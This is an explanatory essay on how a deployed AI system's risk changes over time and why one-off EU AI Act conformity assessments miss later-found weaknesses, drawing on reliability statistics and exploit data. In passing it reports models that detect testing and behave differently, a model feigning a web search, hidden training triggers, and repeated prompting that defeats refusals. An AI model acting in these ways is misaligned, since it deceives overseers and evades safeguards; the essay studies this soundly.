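# How the risk of a deployed AI system changes over time, and what this means for one-time conformity assessment

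## How can a system's risk change when the system does not?

Time-variant risk is risk that changes over the life of a system, including when the system itself stays the same. For example, a door lock protects a house less well once somebody publishes an easy way to open it, even though the lock has not changed. Such changes matter legally for artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union because the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, relies on checks made before a high-risk system reaches the market. If the system's risk later rises, the evidence behind those checks describes conditions that no longer apply.

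The provider of an AI system develops or commissions it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under the provider's own name. The deployer is an organisation or person using the system in a professional capacity, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before the system goes on the market, that it meets the legal requirements. These three definitions follow the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions. Three other terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system fail or do harm, and a patch is a change that removes or narrows that weakness. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone has an exploit for it.

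### The definition of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) classes this as an expected-utility definition, the kind that dominates technical work, and gives the example of volcanoes, where a huge but very unlikely eruption can carry less risk than a moderate one that is far more likely. The July 2026 amendments to the Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but left the definition of risk unchanged. They revised only the definition of a safety component and added definitions for two classes of smaller company.

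An older tradition, from research on natural disasters, splits risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of harm, here the eruption. Exposure covers the people and buildings within its reach. Vulnerability here means how badly they would suffer, which depends on factors such as shelters and evacuation plans. If any one of these components is absent, there is no risk. Zanotti and colleagues argue that probability and severity alone give too little help to anyone who wants to reduce a risk, whereas the components show where to intervene. They do not offer the split as a rival definition. Engineers who find signs of structural failure in a bridge can close it, which reduces the exposure but leaves the hazard unchanged. EU product law reflects some of this thinking. The general product safety regulation of 2023, as worded in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry of the European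 Union Agency for Railways, defines risk in nearly the same terms as the AI Act but names a hazard as the cause of the harm.

The split already accounts for one way in which risk can move while its source stays put: a volcano whose activity never changes becomes more dangerous as a town spreads up its slopes. It fits the door lock less well. Burglars read about locks, and an eruption has no counterpart to that. An account of deliberate attacks needs a separate term for what attackers know. (From here on, "vulnerability" has only the engineers' sense of a weakness in the system.)

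With that term added, the risk of a system at date t is

R(t) = Σₕ pₕ(S, K(t), E(t)) × cₕ

The sum is over the possible harms h, where pₕ is the probability that harm h occurs within the following year and cₕ is its severity. S is the system: its trained parameters, its software, and its safeguards, such as refusal training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help. K(t) is what attackers know about the system at date t, and E(t) is the system's environment at that date, including the surrounding technology and how people use the system. S does not depend on t because nobody changes the system, but R can still change because K and E do.

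The formula makes two simplifications. It treats the severity of each harm, cₕ, as constant, but a failure can do more damage when ten times as many people rely on the system, so cₕ may also depend on E(t). It also adds up harms as if they could all be measured on one scale. The example below uses money, but the AI Act also counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, and these have no obvious price.

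Computer security has long separated similar factors. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, has separate groups of measures for a flaw's innate characteristics, the characteristics that change through outside events, and the flaw's impact on a particular organisation. These correspond roughly to S, K(t) and E(t). Yet the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of such flaws, scores only the innate characteristics and gives users a calculator for the rest, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. NVD also warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk, as one would expect of a score computed without K or E. In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues called for a measure of how far a system can be expected to stay free of breaches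 under particular operating conditions, including attack. They objected that the security levels of their day at best reflected how extensive the safeguards were. On their definition, a statement about security is incomplete unless it specifies the operating conditions, which can change over time.

### Four sources of change

The most familiar source of change is the system itself, which makes S a function of time, S(t). Providers update their products, and some AI systems keep learning in use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of AI that companies run in-house, gives the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and is then fine-tuned daily (trained further on new data) and given new tool connections and workflows throughout February. Each step looks minor, but together they can change what the system can do.

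People can learn more about a system while the system itself stays the same. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) sets out the definitions that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, uses to grade what is known about a flaw. A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has done so. A flaw can reach that last stage while every copy of the product remains exactly as shipped. People can also learn to draw out useful abilities that a model already has. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that users of language models found they could markedly improve a model's performance just by asking it to reason step by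 step.

The technology around a system also changes. Anderljung and colleagues compare an AI model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. Better tools can make the combination of model and tools more capable, even if the model is largely unchanged. New technology can also make knowledge grow faster (in the formula, a change in E speeds up the growth of K). Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) can now find, for about $100 an attempt, a flaw that nobody knew of when the product passed its assessment a week earlier.

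The remaining source of change is the people and data that a system interacts with. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a system regulators class as low-risk can become high-risk with no technical change, because the incentives of those who deploy it have shifted. The working paper is conceptual and measures no such case. For example, errors in a hypothetical tool that summarises job applications would do more harm once a busy recruiter stopped reading the applications.

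Data drift can also change a system's actual risk, whether or not anyone notices. Testers measure a model's error rate on data similar to its training data, and drift occurs when the data it processes in use differ from both. Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, and sometimes the right answer for a given input does. In an invented example, a system that detects skin cancer from photographs errs on 2% of pictures from an old camera and 10% of pictures from a new one. If a hospital moves half its work to the new camera, the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, even though no one has attacked or altered the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users can also cause drift by reacting to a system's outputs.

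The discussion below focuses mainly on changes in what people know about the system and in the technology around it. Providers make updates themselves, and the law calls a change a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (the use for which the provider designed and documented it). Drift leaves traces in the data that a system processes, and there are statistical methods for detecting it. But an exploit that circulates among people the provider doesn't know, or an advance in some unrelated technology, may leave no trace in the provider's records until someone uses it.

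### Actual and estimated risk

A sceptic may object that none of this is a change in risk. On this view, if a researcher finds a flaw in 2026 in a system released in 2024, the system was just as dangerous before the discovery, which only corrected an estimate that was too low.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of modern risk analysis, went further and doubted that there is an absolute risk to estimate. They described a case in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have seen no risk in reaching for his post, while anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal. They concluded that risk is relative to the observer, and that a supposedly absolute risk is always someone else's perception. Even if we accept this, we can still usefully distinguish actual risk from estimated risk. The actual risk,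 as the term is used here, is the figure that an observer with full knowledge of S, K(t) and E(t) would reach. The estimated risk is the figure that the assessor reaches from the available evidence.

Discovering a flaw does not make an accidental failure more likely. A crack in a bridge does not grow because an inspector has seen it. The discovery changes only the estimate of the risk, and if it leads someone to close the bridge, the actual risk falls. Discovery can make a deliberate attack more likely, however, because an attacker cannot exploit a weakness on purpose without knowing about it, or at least knowing enough to follow someone else's instructions. Once an attacker has that knowledge, the probability of harm rises even though the system has not changed. The effect of a discovery therefore depends on who makes it. If the provider's own staff find a flaw and keep it to themselves,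 the estimated risk rises but the actual risk stays the same. A criminal who finds the flaw in secret raises the actual risk without changing the provider's estimate.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system has a vulnerability that permits a misuse that would cost €1 million. On the day of the assessment, no exploit is public. There is a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker will develop one independently within the year, and an attacker who has an exploit has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the harm. The yearly probability of harm is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the expected yearly loss is €1,000. Then someone publishes a working exploit. Attackers are now certain to have one, so the probability rises to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the expected yearly loss to €100,000, although the system has not changed. The provider then issues a partial patch that cuts an attacker's chance of success to 1 in 100,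 which lowers the probability to 0.01 and the expected yearly loss to €10,000.

The patch removes nine tenths of the risk but still leaves ten times as much as there was at the start, because it changes S but not what attackers have learned from the publication. If the patch comes 30 days after the publication, and attacks are equally likely on each of those days, the expected loss over that period is about €8,200, more than eight years' worth at the original rate.

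A careful assessor could have included the chance of publication in the original forecast. Suppose that chance was 1 in 20, and that publication, if it came, would come at the start of the year with no patch to follow. The expected loss for the year was then 0.95 × €1,000 + 0.05 × €100,000 = €5,950, a figure available on the day of the assessment. Publication would show only which of the two forecast outcomes had occurred. A single assessment can therefore, in principle, account for a risk that changes. But the assessor has to estimate the chance of publication, and there is little evidence on which to base such an estimate for weaknesses that testing has not found. The average is also a poor guide to what a provider should do in either case. A provider facing an expected loss of €100,000 a year has reason to patch at once, while one facing €1,000 may not.

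### The argument against a one-time assessment

According to this argument, the evidence in an assessment reflects what people knew and the system's surroundings at the time. Both keep changing, so a single assessment cannot establish the system's risk at later dates.

The argument that a system's risk can change when the system does not has appeared in several fields. Nurse, Creese and De Roure (2018) applied it to networks of connected devices in *Security risk assessment in Internet of Things systems*. They observed that organisations typically reassess a risk when the system or the business around it changes significantly, or when they learn of new kinds of attack. An organisation can see its own changes but depends on outside sources for news of attacks, so if nothing prompts a reassessment, it bears the higher risk without knowing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the difficulty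 under the AI Act to the assessment procedure itself. According to the paper, whether the provider or a third party does the checking, the law assumes that a system is assessed at one point in time and that its behaviour will stay within the limits assessed.

Mayoral-Vilches makes this argument most forcefully, against the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that law, a product is assessed for known exploitable vulnerabilities when it enters the market, so a manufacturer can follow every step correctly and hold a certificate that is out of date a week later. Across 3,549 pairs of software flaws and exploits, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and to zero in 2025. The sample contains only flaws for which an exploit exists, so it shows how quickly exploits appear but not how many flaws are never exploited. It also covers software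 in general, and AI systems may behave differently. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops security AI, and proposes continuous defence by such AI as the remedy. These limitations and the commercial interest don't disprove the trend, but they are a reason to treat the claim that static certification is finished as advocacy.

However, the AI Act describes conformity assessment as a demonstration that a system fulfils certain requirements, which is narrower than a promise that R(t) will stay below some level. The Act also provides for post-market monitoring, in which the provider continues to collect and review evidence on how the system performs in use. Critics may be expecting a guarantee that the certificate never contained, although a deployer or a patient may well read one into it.

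The speed of change also matters. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) models how evidence about a system loses value with age, at a rate that depends on the system. The evidence for a stable classifier in a steady environment might stay valid for years, while an agentic system in a shifting market might need recertifying within weeks. These examples illustrate the model and nobody has measured them, but they show that the disagreement should be about how quickly evidence goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that assurance should hold only while its underlying assumptions do, which for some systems could be a long time. The strength of the argument depends on how fast K(t) and E(t) change for a given system, and on how much of that change the provider's monitoring misses.

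## Why does testing before release miss weaknesses found later?

Testers of a complex system nearly always miss some weaknesses, which people may then find after release. The simplest reason is that testers see only a small sample of the uses that will follow, and a run of successes rules out common failures but not rare ones.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on each use with the same unknown probability p, independently of other uses. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure probability consistent with n failure-free tests at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the exact value as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of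 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial has not shown a particular side effect.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore leave open a failure probability of up to 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that could mean 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million tests without a failure. The bound also assumes that graders caught every failure, and they may overlook a harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they conclude anything from finding none, and the same applies to AI tests.

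The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 failure-free tests of a bank's chatbot were in Maltese. For customers who write in Maltese, the bound is 3 in 100, a hundred times higher than the bound from all 10,000 tests. If the bank later expands in Malta, the old tests become much weaker evidence of the chatbot's overall failure rate than they were at release. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to recalculate such a bound when the mix of real uses differs from the mix in the tests.

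Language models are typically tested on hundreds to thousands of queries but can receive billions a day in use, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if none had yet appeared. From the ten riskiest queries, they projected how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method gets more information from a small sample than counting failures does, but it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

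To predict how often a model would misbehave after release, OpenAI researchers cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. However, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. Limited sample size is harder to overcome, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

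### Critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Extrapolating from an experiment with six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that must be fixed to meet the requirement would take tens of thousands of years at best. They assumed that the probability of failure per input stays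 constant, and noted that if it changes over time, testers need even more data because they have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when a system has run for T hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the developer's record. But even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of an eleventh success at only 11 in 12.

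Extra testing yields less and less because testers tend to meet the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. If a million copies of a system run continuously, one such fault will cause an error in one of them about every two days.

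These results concern extreme requirements, but many AI systems need to meet far weaker ones. Three thousand hours of testing without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, as long as its use does not change. Littlewood and Strigini considered statistical testing a sound method for modest goals like this.

### A worst-case bound

If testers know roughly how many faults a program contains, they can say how bad the remaining ones could be. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from a single fault that causes λ failures an hour. The probability that it stays hidden through T hours of testing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If testers remove every fault that shows itself, the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is

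λe^(−λT).

This is small when λ is large, because testing would almost certainly have exposed the fault. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, take the derivative with respect to λ, which is e^(−λT)(1 − λT). It is zero when λ = 1/T, and at that point the contribution is 1/(eT). The most troublesome faults are therefore those that cause a failure about once in the time available for testing. With N faults, the total cannot exceed

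N/(eT).

For 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.037 failures an hour. That is one failure every 27 hours, even after the developers have tested continuously for six weeks and fixed every fault they found. Doubling the testing time only halves the bound, so guaranteeing no more than one failure in 1,000 hours would take more than four years of continuous testing.

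The bound is pessimistic because it treats every fault as having the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate could be about 4.2 times lower, or about one failure in 115 hours. They checked the theory against an experimental set of programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound. They later derived a tighter bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

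Two of the theory's assumptions matter after release: the number of faults is finite, and the mix of inputs is stable. If a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and fixing would not reduce its failure rate. When a program enters a mode of use that nobody has tried, T for that mode is effectively zero, and the bound gives no useful limit on the failure rate until experience with that mode builds up. Attackers look for untested modes, which ordinary users enter by chance.

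### A lone attacker against a large team

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) illustrates the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical large product that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. A lone attacker with a day job can test for 1,000 hours a year. The army's tester has source code, expert staff and help from allies, which together allow 10 million hours of testing a year.

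Testing finds one bug per 1,000 hours on average, so in a year the attacker finds about one and the tester about 10,000. Those 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson's printed figures of 100,000 bugs and 10% are ten times too high for his own inputs, and the correct ones make his point stronger.) After ten years, the tester still has only about a 10% chance of having found any particular bug, and the attacker has found ten. Despite doing 10,000 times as much work, the tester is at a disadvantage because the attacker can use any flaw, and the tester must have found that particular one to stop the attack.

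The example makes every bug equally hard to find. In a real product, some are much easier to find than others. Both sides tend to find those first, so a well-funded tester will have removed many of the bugs that a lone attacker could find. Anderson considered three other reasons the attacker's advantage might not hold. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then the attacker needs only 100 helpers. Second, a single change, such as a better compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the product small enough for testers to find every bug in it, though he doubted that the market would reward this.

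The most serious challenge to his conclusion came in April 2026, when Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. An earlier model had led to fixes for 22 security bugs, according to Mozilla's account as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that defects are finite, that defenders can now find them all, and that cheap discovery removes the advantage of an attacker who can spend months on a single bug.

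Anderson's own model supports this, provided the tester goes first. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing a thousandfold. The tester's ten billion hours would find all but about 45 of the million bugs. Once the manufacturer had fixed the bugs found, an attacker with a million hours a year would find one of the remaining 45 only about every 22 years. But if the attacker starts first, those million hours would find about 1,000 bugs in the first year. Anyone can use the same kind of tool, and The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. A product that passed its tests before such tools existed is therefore exposed until its provider has retested it with the new tools and fixed what they find.

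### Learned models

Mozilla is optimistic partly because Firefox consists of modules that human engineers can reason about. Mozilla describes the browser as complex but not arbitrarily complex. A language model has no such modules. Its behaviour comes from training, and no line of code makes it refuse a dangerous request.

Nobody can list every input a model might receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and although most are nonsense, a model has to respond to those too. Its response to one input is also a poor guide to its response to a similar one. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the US Defense Department and its contractors, observe that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee what a model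 will do.

Testing an input once can miss a harmful answer, because many models choose their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that a query which a model almost always refuses can still get a useful answer if someone repeats it enough times. If a query gets a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time, but someone who sends the query 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

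It is also unclear what N, the number of faults, would be for a language model. The worst-case bound assumes that faults are separate and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. When developers retrain a model to stop one kind of harmful answer, they adjust parameters that also affect its other answers, so a fix can create or expose a different weakness. A language model may be closer to the theoretical case of countless tiny faults, in which testing brings no improvement, than to the case of 100 distinct faults. No measurement settles this, and how quickly fixes reduce risk in practice has to be judged from evidence on released systems.

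Testers who act as attackers use the techniques they know at the time, and the rule of three does not apply to techniques that were not in the sample. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, predicts that attacks on AI will evolve rapidly, as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s.

Another difficulty is that models, unlike older software, can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of a model and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Developers can therefore reduce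 the problem by replaying conversations when they test for everyday misbehaviour, but they still need invented situations to test rare and extreme requests.

### What theory says about guarantees

According to *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), under some conditions training cannot remove a behaviour so thoroughly that no prompt can draw it out. The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a small weight α. If the two components produce different enough text, there is always some prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved component alone. The length of prompt that guarantees this grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Training that cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer but less than doubles that length.

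The theorem applies to a real model only if the model splits into components in the required way, which is hard to verify. It does not cover a filter outside the model, or a cap on prompt length that is too short for the attack. It also does not apply if α is zero, but testing cannot establish this, since 3/n is above zero for every n.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods fluently. Under stated conditions, no mechanism can have four desirable properties at once when the parts of a model hold conflicting knowledge. One of the paper's theorems covers only a simplified model with a single block, while real language models stack dozens of such blocks. Both papers give a reason to distrust a provider who promises that a model can never produce some kind of output,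 but neither shows that a given commercial system will fail, or how soon.

### Where stronger assurance is possible

Formal verification can also give confidence in a system, without sampling. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, so the rule of three does not apply. Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with it. The proof may contain errors, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Better proof-checking software has greatly reduced the first problem since 1993. The second remains, and it is severe for a language model because nobody has a formal definition of an answer that helps a criminal.

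Verification can work well on the ordinary software around a model, as Anderson hoped it would for a small security-critical core. Suppose a bank lets an AI assistant propose payments, but a short separate program rejects any payment above €500 or to an account the customer has not approved. Engineers can prove that the program enforces both rules, whatever the model writes. This guarantee does not protect the customer from bad financial advice, and it lapses if someone later gives the assistant a second route to the payment system, which is one way new connections create risk.

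A system with few enough possible inputs can be tested on all of them. A model that takes three readings, each on a scale of 100 steps, has a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Butler and Finelli found that even their one-in-a-billion requirement becomes testable for a system that receives inputs rarely, if each test takes a tenth of a second. At one input a day, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years, and at one a month to 16 days. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check each answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly concluded from British defence work that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. None of this applies to systems that accept free text or photographs.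 Even testing every input does not show whether a model's outputs will still be correct after the world has changed.

Layered defences, the usual safeguard for language models, depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose refusal training lets through 1% of harmful requests and a filter misses 1%. If the failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets past both, but if the same requests defeat both layers, 1 in 100 does. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Testing may not reveal that failures are linked. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that fail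 together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence implies. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

Attackers make the dependence between layers worse because they search for requests that get past all of them. Layers still make attacks harder, and they stop many people who would give up after one refusal. They are most useful when they work in different ways. The National Academies discuss hidden triggers, which an attacker plants in the training data to change a model's behaviour later. Testing for every possible trigger is infeasible, so they recommend restricting access to the data and the system, and monitoring performance while the system runs. Testers can simulate an attack to check whether the monitoring detects it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can leave out the provider's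 filters and monitoring.

The remaining option is to restrict what a system may do. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) requires claims of dependability to specify the conditions they cover, as Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues require for security. Engineers restrict a bridge's use by setting a weight limit with a margin, and a bridge that carries 40 tonnes safely will also carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning needs smooth behaviour and a known source of stress, and software usually has neither. For example, a model that answers a hard question correctly may still fail on an easy one.

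Operating limits therefore help an AI system mainly by excluding whole classes of use and by capping the damage, as the €500 rule does. They work best when software enforces them. If a limit appears only in the instructions for use, a careful deployer may follow it, but busy staff may forget it and it won't stop an attacker. Kapusta and colleagues accordingly restrict their central assurance claim to a system operating within its defined scope, and make it conditional on retesting the system at regular intervals or when something important changes.

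## How often are weaknesses found after release, and does fixing them lower the risk?

People regularly find weaknesses in software years after its release. In large open-source projects, the flaws that developers fix have been in the code for about four years on average. The record for AI systems is shorter, but British government testers have defeated the safeguards of every system they examined. Fixing a flaw usually lowers the risk, by an amount that depends on how many other flaws remain and how quickly users install the fix.

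### How long flaws stay hidden

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the lifetime of software flaws, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The study obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. For 1,171 of them, it had hand-checked records of when the flaw entered the code. It estimated the rest from the code's editing history, a method that gives reliable averages but can be wrong about any single flaw. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078. Project means ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is built, to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

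The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of flaws still unfixed t days after they entered the code is about

e^(−t/1501).

About 78% of flaws would still be undiscovered after one year, 38% after four and 9% after ten. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that a hidden flaw is found in the next year is about 22%, whether it was introduced yesterday or five years ago. A product's age is therefore no reason to expect that its remaining flaws will stay hidden. The data include only flaws that somebody found, and counting those still in the code would raise the average time to discovery.

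Outsiders sometimes know about flaws that the provider does not. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, used the 2002 to 2016 records of a private group that develops exploits. The records covered more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that had no public patch when the group found them. The group took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found the vulnerability. A quarter stayed out of view for less than 1.5 years, and another quarter for more than 9.5. During that time, the actual risk was higher than a provider could have estimated from its own records.

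Other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock of secret flaws in a typical year. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that reliably predicted whether a flaw would stay secret for a short or long time. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the dataset is small and may be unrepresentative. It also shows how often secret flaws become public, but not how often a rival intelligence agency finds the same flaws and keeps them secret.

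### From disclosure to attack

Defenders now have very little time to respond after disclosure of the flaws that attackers want most. Google's threat researchers calculate that the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began on average a week before a patch existed. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, and found that exploitation followed disclosure by three days on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

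Yet Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, puts the median at 80 days. The figures differ because the samples and measures do. A few flaws that attackers used for months before anyone else knew of them can pull a mean below zero. Rapid7 counts only flaws of high or critical severity. VulnCheck counts every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the period, however old the flaw is. Its sample contains 884 flaws for 2025 and 495 for the first half of 2026, which the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down by delay:

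| Time from publication of the flaw to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

Garrity concludes that attackers are moving faster from the fall in the median time to exploitation, which was 120 days in 2025. The table supports this only weakly. The share of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the median fell largely because flaws more than two years old made up a smaller part of the total. The share exploited by the day of publication, which was 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), shows no steady trend either. Mayoral-Vilches's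 median of zero days for 2025 measures the time until a working exploit exists, and attackers may not use it immediately.

The table also shows that old flaws stay dangerous. In the first half of 2026, 30% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year.

Attackers ignore most published flaws. For every 1,000 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 14 to its list of exploited ones, compared with 27 in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because publications grew much faster than known exploitation. Some of the new flaws will join the list later, so the fall may be partly temporary. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because a flaw used once against a hobbyist's website counts the same as one used against a thousand hospitals. Data from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, are somewhat better because they cover actual break-ins.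 Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in, used in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

Organisations often leave known flaws unpatched for months. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating agency's finding that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch others. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years. If attacks start on the third day and an organisation patches on the 87th, it is exposed for twelve weeks to attacks that a patch could have stopped.

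### Weaknesses found in AI systems

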